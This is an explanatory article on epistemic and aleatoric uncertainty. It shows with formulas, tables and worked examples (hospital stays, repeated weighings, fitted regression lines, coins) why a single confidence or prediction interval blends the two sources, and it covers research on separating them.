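# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why ordinary confidence intervals blend them

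## Two sources of uncertainty and the intervals used to report them

The total uncertainty of a prediction is made up of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows the true pattern. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true pattern, for example because there is little training data. Engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers distinguish the two mainly because they call for different remedies.

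Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how long patients stay after a hip operation. For a woman of ninety-three, the model predicts six days, with a range from two to ten. The range may be wide because patients of her age and health really differ that much, with one going home on the third day and another catching an infection. It may also be wide because the hospital has operated on only four people over ninety, too few to establish what is usual at that age. If the hospital has too few records, it should collect more. If patients really differ, a thousand more records would barely change the range, and the hospital would do better to measure more about each patient, such as muscle strength before the operation or whether anyone is at home to help.

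*An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) illustrates the problem with a factory camera that inspects parts. From the camera's angle, a speck of dust looks the same as an impurity in the material. More labelled photographs will not help the model tell them apart, but a worker can turn the part over and look again.

### The pattern and the noise

Both kinds of uncertainty have a place in one short equation, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, give as a standard assumption of classical statistics:

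y = f(x) + noise

Here x stands for the inputs (the patient's age and health), y for the outcome (days in hospital) and f for the true pattern. f(x) is the average outcome among all cases with the input x, and the noise is the difference between one case's outcome and that average. Textbooks often assume that the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) that does not depend on x.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the noise term. A doctor who knew f exactly would know the average stay of patients like this woman, but still would not know which day she will go home. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f, which a learning algorithm has to estimate from a finite list of inputs and noisy outcomes.

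The amount of noise can vary from one input to another. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) give the example of a neural network that estimates distances from a photograph. A picture full of texture and strong perspective lines should allow a confident estimate, but a picture of a bare wall should leave a lot of uncertainty. Statisticians call noise that varies in this way heteroscedastic.

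Ignorance about f can have more than one cause. If the hospital fits a straight line to its records but the true pattern is a curve, no straight line will match it, however many patients the hospital adds. With few patients, the hospital may also miss the best straight line. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, count both problems as epistemic. They call doubt about the choice of line or curve "model uncertainty" and doubt about the fit "approximation uncertainty". Kendall and Gal, however, use "model uncertainty" for all epistemic uncertainty.

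When a prediction concerns a category instead of a number, there is no noise term to add. The true pattern is a set of probabilities, one for each category, and aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt that remains for someone who knows those probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both questions. A dictionary settles the second (the word means "head"), but even the best possible model of the coin gives only probabilities. They also use Kull and Flach's earlier example of a weather forecaster, who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence, for lack of data.

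### Intervals for an average and for the next case

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the average. A fair die has an average of 3.5, its faces lie 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 away from that, and the squares of those distances average about 2.92. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, about 1.71 for the die. It is in the original units, and for noise it is usually written σ (sigma). Variances are useful because they add when the sources are independent. If two independent sources of uncertainty have standard deviations of 3 and 4 days, their variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the total standard deviation is 5 days, not 7.

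A confidence interval is a range for a fixed, unknown quantity, such as an average. A prediction interval is a range for the next single observation. Luko and Brown make the same distinction in their overview of statistical intervals for the standards organisation ASTM, and remark that the topic is not generally well understood.

Rolling a fair die shows how much the two intervals can differ. After 100 rolls, a 95% confidence interval for the average typically extends about 0.3 to each side of a value near 3.5. After 10,000 rolls, it extends about 0.03 to each side. The 95% prediction interval for the next roll runs from 1 to 6 in both cases. It can't shrink because any five faces together come up only 83% of the time, so a 95% range must include all six.

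In terms of the equation, the confidence interval is a range for f(x) and the prediction interval is a range for y. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the pattern, though noise also affects its width by making the average harder to estimate. The prediction interval allows for both uncertainty about the pattern and the noise in the observation itself. *Predicting a Future Observation*, a set of university lecture notes from WPI, considers a forecaster who already knows the true average. This forecaster has no uncertainty about the pattern, but the next observation will still miss the forecast by an amount whose standard deviation is σ.

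In the hospital example, suppose there are records for nine hundred patients aged seventy, with an average stay of four days and a standard deviation of a day and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.9 to 4.1 days, and the prediction interval for the next such patient runs from about one day to seven. A manager budgeting for hundreds of these patients needs the confidence interval, but a daughter planning when to pick up one patient needs the prediction interval, because the confidence interval would badly mislead her about how much a single stay can vary.

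The percentage attached to an interval describes the procedure that produced it. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering statistics handbook, explains that if we drew many samples from the same population and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true average. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. For prediction intervals, coverage is the share of new observations that fall inside, which anyone can check once the outcomes are known.

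Good coverage overall can hide poor coverage for some cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold at practically every input separately. If one patient in ten is a complicated case, and the intervals contain the true length of stay for 98% of routine patients but only 68% of complicated ones, marginal coverage is 95% even though the intervals for complicated patients are far too narrow.

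Bayesian statisticians, who describe unknown quantities with probabilities, report a credible interval instead. This range contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand.

In everyday speech all of these are "confidence intervals", including the hospital's range from two to ten days. Specialists do not always keep the types separate either. Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo report in *Coverage Intervals* that the intervals in the international guide to measurement uncertainty are formally identical to conventional confidence intervals for means, but are interpreted there more as if they were credible intervals, or else tolerance intervals, which are ranges for a stated share of a population. From here on, "confidence interval" means a range for a fixed unknown such as an average, "prediction interval" means a range for the next single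 observation, and "interval" alone can mean either. By these definitions, the common complaint that confidence intervals blend two uncertainties applies most clearly to prediction intervals.

### Where the terms come from

"Aleatory", the older form of "aleatoric", comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The report gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Analysts may not know how often it does so, but they can reduce this epistemic uncertainty through experiments. Even when they know the rate, whether a false alarm will occur on a given day is still a matter of chance, and the main way to reduce this aleatory uncertainty is to make the detector more reliable. Research does not always reduce uncertainty,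 because it may reveal sources of doubt that no one had recognised.

Engineers who study rare disasters used the terms "epistemic" and "aleatory" well before machine-learning researchers did. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews guidance on earthquake hazards from a committee of seismic experts, who wanted analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. The committee defined epistemic uncertainty as the part due to incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, and aleatory uncertainty as the part inherent in a random phenomenon. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a widely cited article on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none.

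Machine learning researchers long did without the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, the source of a system's uncertainty may not change the best answer if the system has to answer at once. The source matters when the system can decline to answer or ask for more data first. They credit Senge and colleagues with drawing the distinction explicitly in 2014, in work on medical decisions. Kendall and Gal then brought it into deep learning, with networks that label each pixel of a street scene or estimate its distance from the camera. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera, and their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were high where the scene was visually difficult. In one image where the network failed to recognise a footpath, only the epistemic estimate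 rose. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey collected the definitions and methods developed by then.

Some authors call aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty "systematic", which can mislead a physicist. Duarte and colleagues point out that particle physicists usually imagine running the same experiment for longer. Their statistical uncertainty then shrinks while their systematic uncertainty does not, which looks like the reverse of what the labels suggest.

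### A distribution over possible models

Ordinary training produces a single model, which is one estimate of f. A single model doesn't show how many others would have fit the same records almost as well, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which of these models is right. Many methods for measuring it therefore keep a collection of candidate models and give more weight to the plausible ones.

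Bayesian inference supplies the weights. It starts from a prior, a distribution over models before the data come in. It then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigns to the data, and rescales the results to add up to one. The new weights are the posterior.

For example, a coin might be bent, so that its chance of heads could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If these three models start with equal weight, the average chance of heads on the next flip is 50%. If five of the first ten flips come up heads, the weight of the fair-coin model rises from a third to about 0.54, and the other two fall to about 0.23 each. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, the two bent-coin models together have only about 0.0003 of the weight. The forecast for the next flip is 50% at all three points, but by the last one the epistemic uncertainty has nearly gone, leaving the aleatoric uncertainty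 of a fair coin.

Structural engineers face the same two sources of uncertainty when they compute the probability that a structure fails. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.0027. That figure is exact for this model, but the engineer has only estimated the averages. If the true average load is 25, the probability of failure is about 0.01. Each candidate model has its own failure probability, so uncertainty about the model gives a distribution over failure probabilities.

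In a neural network, the candidates are settings of the weights, the adjustable numbers that training determines (no relation to the plausibility weights above). One complete setting is one model. Kendall and Gal put a prior on these numbers, and the posterior then describes the settings that remain plausible after training. Duarte and colleagues write the prediction that results as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

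where D is the training data and φ a setting of the network. The integral is an average over models, and it doubles as a recipe. Draw a model from the posterior, compute its average outcome for the input x, add random noise, record the result, and repeat many times. The computed averages differ from draw to draw because of epistemic uncertainty, the added noise is the aleatoric part, and the recorded results as a whole show the total. For hospital patients of seventy the averages would nearly coincide. For a woman of ninety-three, with four comparable cases on record, they would scatter.

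Henning draws the same contrast with a Gaussian process, a method that keeps a distribution over curves. The band around the prediction stays wide where outcomes vary widely for similar inputs, however many points one adds. It is also wide where there are no points, because the curve could take almost any value there, but data from that region would narrow it.

For a large network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly because that would require averaging over every possible setting of the weights, so researchers use approximations. Duarte and colleagues note that any particular prior on the weights is also hard to justify, because people have almost no insight into what individual weights in a deep network do, although the resulting models may still predict well.

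## What fewer observations and more noise each do to an interval

A short formula gives both parts of the uncertainty exactly for repeated readings of a single quantity, whereas researchers can only approximate them for a large network. Suppose a laboratory weighs the same sample n times on one scale. Each reading is the true average, μ (mu), plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. There are no inputs, so the true pattern is just the number μ. The laboratory doesn't know μ, so it uses the average of its readings, ȳ, both to estimate μ and to forecast the next reading.

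### How the two variances add up

The next reading will be μ plus a new bit of noise. The lecture notes from WPI therefore write the error of the forecast as a sum:

next reading − ȳ = (μ − ȳ) + new noise

The difference μ − ȳ is there only because the laboratory doesn't know the true average. Its variance follows from the rule that independent variances add. The noise terms in the n readings have a total variance of nσ². Averaging divides their sum by n, which divides the variance by n², so ȳ has a variance of σ²/n. The new noise has a variance of σ², and it is independent of the earlier readings, so

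variance of the forecast error = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

Here σ² is the aleatoric part and σ²/n is the epistemic part. The epistemic part is 1/(n + 1) of their sum, which is half after one reading, a fifth after four, and about 1% after 100. This share doesn't depend on σ, so it is the same for a crude scale and a precise one after the same number of readings.

Subtracting σ² from the total variance gives the epistemic part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest doing this for Gaussian processes, but they add that the quantities involved are not easy to estimate.

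### From variances to 95% intervals

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If the laboratory knew σ, it could multiply the standard deviation of its forecast error by 1.96 and have its interval. Usually it has to estimate σ from the same readings, using their standard deviation s, and it then needs a larger multiplier, t. The two 95% intervals are

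for the true average: ȳ ± t · s / √n

for the next reading: ȳ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution and is 1.98 for 100 readings, 2.06 for 25 and 3.18 for 4. *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (University of Maryland, 2005) proves that if the noise is normal, a prediction interval built this way contains the next reading in exactly 95% of repeated samples.

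WPI gives the example of four diabetic rats, each with an artificial pancreas. An hour after a dose of glucose, their blood sugar was 266, 149, 161 and 220 mg per 100 ml, with an average of 199 and a standard deviation of 54.4. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 112 to 286. The prediction interval for a fifth rat runs from about 6 to 392, which rules out very little.

### Changing one thing at a time

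The table starts from 100 readings with s = 1, then changes either the number of readings or the noise. Each entry is the half-width of a 95% interval, which is the distance from its centre to either end.

| Readings (n) | Noise (s) | Half-width for the average | Half-width for the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.41 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.40 | 3.99 |
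| 100 | 4 | 0.79 | 7.98 |

Reducing the number of readings from 100 to 25 doubles the width of the confidence interval but widens the prediction interval by only about 6%. With four readings, the confidence interval is eight times as wide as with 100, while the prediction interval is less than twice as wide. More noise widens both intervals by the same factor, so if the sample standard deviation s doubles, both widths double.

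Adding readings soon does little to narrow the prediction interval. At 100 readings its half-width is already 1.99, and no number of further readings can bring it below 1.96 while σ stays at 1.

Suppose a laboratory has 25 readings with s = 1 and can afford either 75 more readings or a scale with half the noise. The choice makes almost no difference to the interval for the average, whose half-width falls from 0.41 to 0.20 with more readings and to 0.21 with the better scale. For the next reading, the half-width falls from 2.10 to only 1.99 with more readings, but to 1.05 with the better scale.

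There are also forecasts that lie between the two intervals. A manager may want a range for the average of the next ten cases, for example. NIST's *Prediction Limits* gives the half-width for the average of m new readings as

t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

With 100 past readings and a sample standard deviation of 1, the 95% prediction interval has a half-width of 1.99 for one new reading, 0.66 for the average of ten and 0.28 for the average of a hundred. As more new readings are averaged, the half-width approaches 0.20, that of the confidence interval for the true mean. Averaging reduces the noise in the new readings but not the error in ȳ, the mean of the past readings, because that error shifts every forecast by the same amount.

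### Not knowing how large the noise is

With four readings, the epistemic part of the variance is only a quarter of the aleatoric part, which is too little to explain why the prediction interval is so much wider than at 100 readings. Someone who knew μ and knew that σ was 1 would use a half-width of 1.96. If they knew σ but had to estimate μ from four readings, the half-width would be 1.96 × √1.25 = 2.19, by the formula in the companion notes from the University of Maryland (2005). If they didn't know σ either, it would be 3.56. Not knowing μ therefore adds 0.23 to the half-width, and not knowing σ adds another 1.37.

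The penalty is large because four readings give a poor estimate of the scale's noise. If they happen to fall close together, the scale looks much more precise than it is. In 95% of samples of four from a normal distribution, s lies between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true σ. With 100 readings, the range is 0.86 to 1.14. The larger t compensates for the samples in which s is too small. With only two readings, t rises to 12.7, and the half-width for the next reading is 15.6 times s.

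A laboratory can avoid most of this penalty if it already knows σ, for example from thousands of earlier weighings of other samples on the same scale. In the rat example, a researcher who knew from past experiments that σ was 54.4 could narrow the range for the fifth rat from 6–392 to 80–318 without testing another animal. BSI's *Statistical interpretation of data*, an international standard on prediction intervals, gives separate methods for known and unknown standard deviations.

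Doubt about σ is also epistemic uncertainty, but it is easy to overlook because the formula σ²(1 + 1/n) doesn't include it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome for a given input, and counts everything else as epistemic. On this definition, the whole increase from 1.96 to 3.56 is epistemic. A machine-learning method that measures only doubt about the average would miss most of that increase.

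Even with the right multiplier, the 95% is an average over many samples. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 9* (2015) illustrates this by fitting lines to simulated data, with 42 points for each line. When the simulation fits a new line before every prediction, the intervals reach their stated coverage in the long run. If it keeps predicting from one fitted line, the coverage settles near 95% but not exactly on it, no matter how many new observations are tested. With samples of four, the coverage can be far from 95%. If s is 0.27σ, the interval extends about 0.95σ to each side and would contain only about 66% of new readings, even with a perfect estimate of the average.

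The multipliers also depend on the noise being normal. This matters little for the confidence interval in a large sample, because an average of many readings is close to normal even if the individual readings are not. WPI cautions that a large sample does not solve the problem for the prediction interval, which concerns one reading. Hospital stays, for example, cannot be negative, and a few are very long. If they average four days with a standard deviation of three, the formula gives a range from about minus two to ten days, however many patients the hospital has on record.

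### Noise makes the average harder to learn

The variance used for a prediction interval is the sum of an aleatoric part, σ², and an epistemic part, σ²/n, where n is the number of readings. The confidence interval contains only the epistemic part, whose standard deviation is σ/√n. Raising σ therefore raises epistemic uncertainty even if the number of readings stays the same. The same is true of fitted lines, where both parts of the prediction variance are proportional to σ² (Carnegie Mellon University).

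In the table, raising s from 1 to 4 with the same 100 readings widens the confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.79. The laboratory would need about 1,600 readings to bring it back to 0.20.

This is because the laboratory can measure μ only through noisy readings. With a perfect scale, one reading would give the true average. In general, though, ignorance can remain even without noise. Two noiseless points determine a straight line, but if the pattern could be any smooth curve, they don't determine its values between them.

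Bayesian inference gives nearly the same result, with one difference. Jones, in *Epistemic and aleotoric uncertainty in statistical models*, fits a line through the origin and starts with a normal prior for its slope, with a variance of 1. After the data are in, the variance of the slope is

1 / (1 + Σx²/σ²)

where Σx² is the sum of the squared inputs. More observations increase Σx² and make the slope more certain, while more noise makes it less certain. If Σx² is 100, the standard deviation of the slope is about 0.10 when σ = 1 and about 0.37 when σ = 4, so four times the noise brings almost four times the doubt. However large the noise becomes, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1, its value before there were any data. At worst, the observations teach nothing.

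The two kinds of uncertainty therefore tend to rise together. If complicated patients vary more in how long they stay, a hospital needs data on more of them to estimate their average stay with the same precision. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty that is higher where the noise is higher may therefore be correct. Estimates from neural networks do not follow this pattern consistently. When the training examples were noisier, the epistemic estimate rose in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) but stayed about constant in *Position* (2026).

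### A fitted line widens away from the data

When we fit a line instead of a single average, epistemic uncertainty depends on where the prediction is made. We write x₀ for the input of the new case, x̄ for the average of the inputs in the data, and Sxx for the sum of their squared distances from x̄. Sxx is large when there are many observations or their inputs are far apart.

A fitted line can be wrong in its height at x̄ or in its slope. An error in height shifts every prediction equally. An error in slope does no harm at x̄, where the line pivots, and more and more harm further away. Penn State's *Lesson 8* starts its proof from the variances of these two errors, σ²/n for the height and σ²/Sxx for the slope. The slope error shifts the prediction by an amount proportional to the distance x₀ − x̄, so its variance is multiplied by the square of that distance. The two errors are independent,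 which gives

variance of the fitted line at x₀ = σ²(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

variance of the forecast error at x₀ = σ²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The 1 in the forecast error again represents the noise in the new observation, and the other terms represent uncertainty about the line. The 95% half-width is t times the square root of the whole expression, with s in place of σ. Here t is slightly larger than before because there are two numbers to estimate, the height and the slope.

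If d is the distance from x̄ in standard deviations of the inputs, the epistemic variance at that distance is (1 + d²) times its value at x̄. At two standard deviations, the epistemic variance is the same as it would be at x̄ with a fifth of the data. At three, it is the same as it would be at x̄ with a tenth of the data.

Two real examples come from Penn State. In *Lesson 8*, the time until the Old Faithful geyser next erupts depends on how long its last eruption lasted. The data cover 107 eruptions, which lasted 3.46 minutes on average. In *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, the death rate from skin cancer in 49 US states depends on latitude, which averages 39.5 degrees. The table gives the half-widths of the 95% intervals, in minutes for the geyser and in deaths per 10 million people for skin cancer.

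| Prediction | Half-width for the average | Half-width for one new case |
|---|---|---|
| Geyser, after an eruption of 3.5 minutes | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Geyser, after an eruption of 4.8 minutes | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Skin cancer, 40 degrees north | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| Skin cancer, 28 degrees north | 14.9 | 41.2 |

At 28 degrees, roughly the latitude of Orlando, the confidence interval is 2.7 times as wide as at 40 degrees. The 49 states give about as much information about the average there as seven states at that latitude would. But the prediction interval is only 6% wider, because most of its width comes from noise. Someone who looked only at the prediction intervals could easily miss that 28 degrees lies at the edge of the data.

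An experimenter who can choose the inputs can also reduce epistemic uncertainty by spreading them out. With the same number of observations, doubling the spread of the inputs makes Sxx four times as large and halves the uncertainty about the slope. An engineer can do this when testing a material at different temperatures, but a hospital can't choose its patients' ages.

### When the line has the wrong shape

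The formula widens the band on the assumption that the pattern is a straight line. *Prediction and Robustness* warns that there is no evidence the line continues outside the range of the data, and the extra width doesn't allow for a bend. If a hospital has records of patients aged sixty to eighty-five, its interval for a woman of ninety-three allows for error in the slope, but not for the possibility that recovery slows sharply after ninety.

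A model with the wrong shape can also give misleading intervals within the range of the data. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture fits a line to daily deaths and temperature in Chicago. With thousands of observations, the confidence band is narrow. It widens towards the hottest days, as the formula requires, but not enough to include the estimate from a flexible curve fitted to the same data. According to the lecture, this is a sign that the line is systematically wrong at high temperatures. More days of data would have narrowed the band without correcting the line's shape.

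A model's bias is the systematic gap between its average prediction and the truth, and standard intervals leave it out. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, lists bias as a source of uncertainty but then treats the linear model as correct. Its example predicts sales in a city from spending on television and radio advertising. For $100,000 on television and $20,000 on radio, the confidence interval for average sales is 10,985 to 11,528, and the prediction interval for one city is 7,930 to 14,580.

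The width of that prediction interval comes almost entirely from s, which estimates everything the model fails to explain. Some of this may be randomness in sales, but s also includes the effects of missing inputs and of a wrong shape. With television spending as the only input, s was 3.26 (in thousands). Adding radio spending lowered it to 1.68. The model still overestimated sales in cities where most of the budget went to one medium, and underestimated them where the budget was divided. The chapter then adds a term for the joint effect of television and radio. This term explains 69% of the variability that the earlier model left over, so most of what the prediction interval had counted as noise was a pattern that model could not represent.

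## Why one interval cannot show which source made it wide

The width of a prediction interval depends on both the amount of noise and the number of readings, so a reader cannot work out either from the width alone. The half-width for the next reading is t · s · √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of readings, s is their standard deviation, and t depends only on n for a given confidence level. Any half-width can therefore come from any number of readings from two upwards, if s has the right value.

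In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a blog post from a course on forecasting, Recht (2026) writes that forecasters usually build such intervals from a single estimated variance. That number combines every source of uncertainty in the forecast. Recht also admits having no idea what to do with the resulting error bars.

### Two laboratories with the same interval

Suppose a new laboratory has a good scale but has taken only four readings, with s = 1. An old laboratory has a worse scale and has taken 100 readings, with s = 1.784. For both, the 95% prediction interval for the next reading extends 3.56 to each side of the mean.

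Another 96 readings would reduce the new laboratory's half-width to 1.99 if s stays at 1, while another 9,900 would reduce the old laboratory's only to 3.50. The new laboratory should take more readings and the old one should buy a better scale, but neither could tell this from the width of its interval.

The table lists some other combinations that give the same prediction interval. The last column shows how far the half-width for the next reading would fall with unlimited readings, if s is the true noise.

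| Readings (n) | Noise (s) | Half-width for the next reading | Half-width for the average | Next reading, unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 3.56 | 2.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.56 | 1.59 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 3.56 | 1.07 | 2.94 |
| 25 | 1.69 | 3.56 | 0.70 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 0.35 | 3.50 |

Algorithms that choose their own training examples face the same problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if such an algorithm requests examples wherever its total uncertainty is high, it may pick a region where the epistemic part is already low and only the noise is large. It would then use its budget on examples that teach it almost nothing.

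A reader can tell the two laboratories apart if each also reports the confidence interval for its average, which is ±1.59 for the new laboratory and ±0.35 for the old one. Dividing the half-width for the average by the half-width for the next reading cancels t and s, leaving 1/√(n + 1). For the new laboratory this ratio is 0.447, or 1/√5, so n must be 4. The square of the ratio, 1/(n + 1), is the epistemic share of the forecast variance. This share leaves out uncertainty about σ, because that uncertainty enlarges t, which cancels in the ratio.

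The confidence interval alone cannot show which source made it wide either. Four readings with s = 0.22 would also give ±0.35 for the average, but the interval for the next reading would be ±0.79 instead of ±3.56.

### Correct coverage does not identify the source

Both laboratories' intervals have the right coverage, even though the laboratories took different numbers of readings. A coverage check compares intervals with outcomes, and each outcome differs from the forecast by the error in the average plus the noise in the new reading. The check therefore tests total uncertainty.

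A model can even be right about the spread of outcomes when a better model could predict them more precisely. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are routine cases who stay three days on average, and half are complicated cases who stay seven. Within each group the standard deviation is 1.5 days. The hospital's model has not learned to distinguish the groups, so it predicts five days for everyone. Its errors combine the variation within each group with the two-day difference between each group's average and five, so their variance is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 and their standard deviation is 2.5 days. At a second hospital, every patient has the same expected stay of five days, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Both models correctly give a mean of five days and a standard deviation of 2.5, but only the first hospital could reduce the standard deviation to 1.5, by using a model that distinguishes the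 groups.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves the general version of this result. A model is calibrated if its predicted distributions are correct on average over the cases that receive the same prediction. The variance that a calibrated model predicts is the true noise variance plus the variance that comes from giving the same prediction to cases whose true distributions differ.

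Recalibrating a model after training, as conformal prediction does for intervals, doesn't show which source made an interval wide. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this recalibration gives a decision maker no information about how far a particular prediction may be from the truth. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that a model that meets a stricter standard than ordinary calibration is guaranteed to give estimates of aleatoric uncertainty that are right on average.

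### When the shape of a band gives a clue

A model with inputs produces a band of intervals, one for each input, and the band can contain more information than a single width. If the noise is the same size everywhere, any change in width from one input to another must be epistemic. In Penn State's skin cancer data, the half-width of the prediction interval for one new state grows from 38.8 at 40 degrees north to 41.2 at 28 degrees. Because variances add, we compare the squares of these half-widths, which differ by 192. The confidence intervals for the fitted line at the same latitudes have half-widths of 5.5 and 14.9, whose squares also differ by 192. A reader could therefore use the prediction band alone to work out how much less certain the line is in the south.

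This method shows only how doubt differs between inputs. Doubt that is equally large at every input, such as doubt about the height of the line, widens the band by the same amount everywhere, so the method cannot distinguish it from noise.

When the noise is uneven, a widening band no longer shows which source made it wide. If death rates vary more among southern states than among northern ones, a model that allows for this will also produce a band that widens towards the south. A model that assumes even noise will still produce the band that the formula gives, and the reader's subtraction will give a wrong answer.

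*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) illustrates both situations in one figure. The true pattern is a smooth wave. There are many precise observations for inputs from 0 to 3, none from 3 to 7, and a few noisy ones from 7 to 10. The uncertainty band widens over the gap, and a reader who knows there are no data there can attribute the width to ignorance. From 7 to 10, the data are both scarce and very noisy. The caption attributes the uncertainty there to noise, but the shortage of data must also contribute, and the band does not show how much.

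Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that when a Gaussian process fits a flexible curve, the width of its intervals depends on both the noise variance and the length-scale, which controls how quickly the curve can change. The effects of the two can be hard to separate, because the same scattered points may fit a smooth curve with a lot of noise about as well as a wiggly curve with very little.

### Two coins with the same probability

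A single probability, like the width of an interval, cannot show which source the uncertainty came from. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another could have any chance of heads from 0 to 1, all equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both coins.

The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/3 for the unknown one. The unknown coin has a 1/2 probability of heads on the first toss. If it lands heads, it probably favours heads, so the probability of a second head rises to 2/3, and 1/2 times 2/3 is 1/3. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 for the fair coin and 1/11 for the unknown one.

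If p is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of two heads is the average of p² over all the plausible values of p. By the definition of variance,

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

For the unknown coin this is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The excess over the fair coin, 1/12, is the variance of p, which measures uncertainty about the coin's probability of heads. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance of a single flip is 1/4 for both coins. This variance is all aleatoric for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 is epistemic.

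In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl compared an ordinary coin with one minted in a dishonest gambler's basement. Someone who had to bet on the next flip without knowing which way the gambler's coin leans would treat both as fair. The coins differ in how much further evidence could change the bet. Pearl also imagined a defective machine that makes 49% two-headed coins, 49% two-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The first flip of a coin from this machine has a 50% chance of heads. If the coin then comes up tails once and heads once, it must be fair, so the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50% even though the type of coin is no longer in doubt.

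The contrast also exists with more than two categories. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty together, describes the two extremes. All plausible models give the same spread-out probabilities when there is only noise, whereas with only ignorance each model is certain of its answer but the models favour different answers. Averaging the models' predictions can give the same probabilities in both cases.

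A decision can depend on the difference, as Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show in *From Predictions to Decisions*. A recommendation system has to suggest two of four films to a customer who is equally likely to have either of two tastes. The first film will almost certainly please customers with one taste and disappoint the others, and the second does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of success. The other two films each have a 62% chance. They look better individually, but there is about a 13% chance that the customer likes neither. The first two make a better pair because almost any customer will like one of them.

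### The Total Uncertainty Trap

Researchers who test a method for separating the two uncertainties can be misled in the same way. An obvious test is to remove training data and check that the epistemic estimate rises, then add noise and check that the aleatoric estimate rises. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a method can pass both checks without separating anything, simply by reporting total uncertainty under both names. They call this the Total Uncertainty Trap.

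The prediction interval for the next reading widens when there are fewer readings, which raises epistemic uncertainty, and when the noise grows, which raises aleatoric uncertainty. It could therefore be taken as a measure of either.

The proof uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If A is the true aleatoric uncertainty of each case and E the true epistemic uncertainty, then

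covariance of (A + E) with A = variance of A + covariance of A with E

Aleatoric uncertainty (A) and epistemic uncertainty (E) both vary from case to case, so the total rises with each of them unless they tend to move in opposite directions. If A and E are unrelated and vary equally, the total has a correlation of 0.71 with each. A good estimate of A should then have no correlation with E.

de Jong and colleagues therefore require two properties. Consistency means that an estimate follows the source it is supposed to measure. Orthogonality means that it does not also follow the other source, beyond any real connection between the two. To test orthogonality, researchers have to make the opposite comparisons as well: remove data and see whether the aleatoric estimate stays the same, then add noise and see whether the epistemic estimate does.

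One example is a system that classifies photographs. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, the system should ask a person. If something blocks the view of the object, a person can't identify it either, so the system should take another picture. Total uncertainty would be high in both cases, so it would not help the system choose between asking a person and taking another picture.

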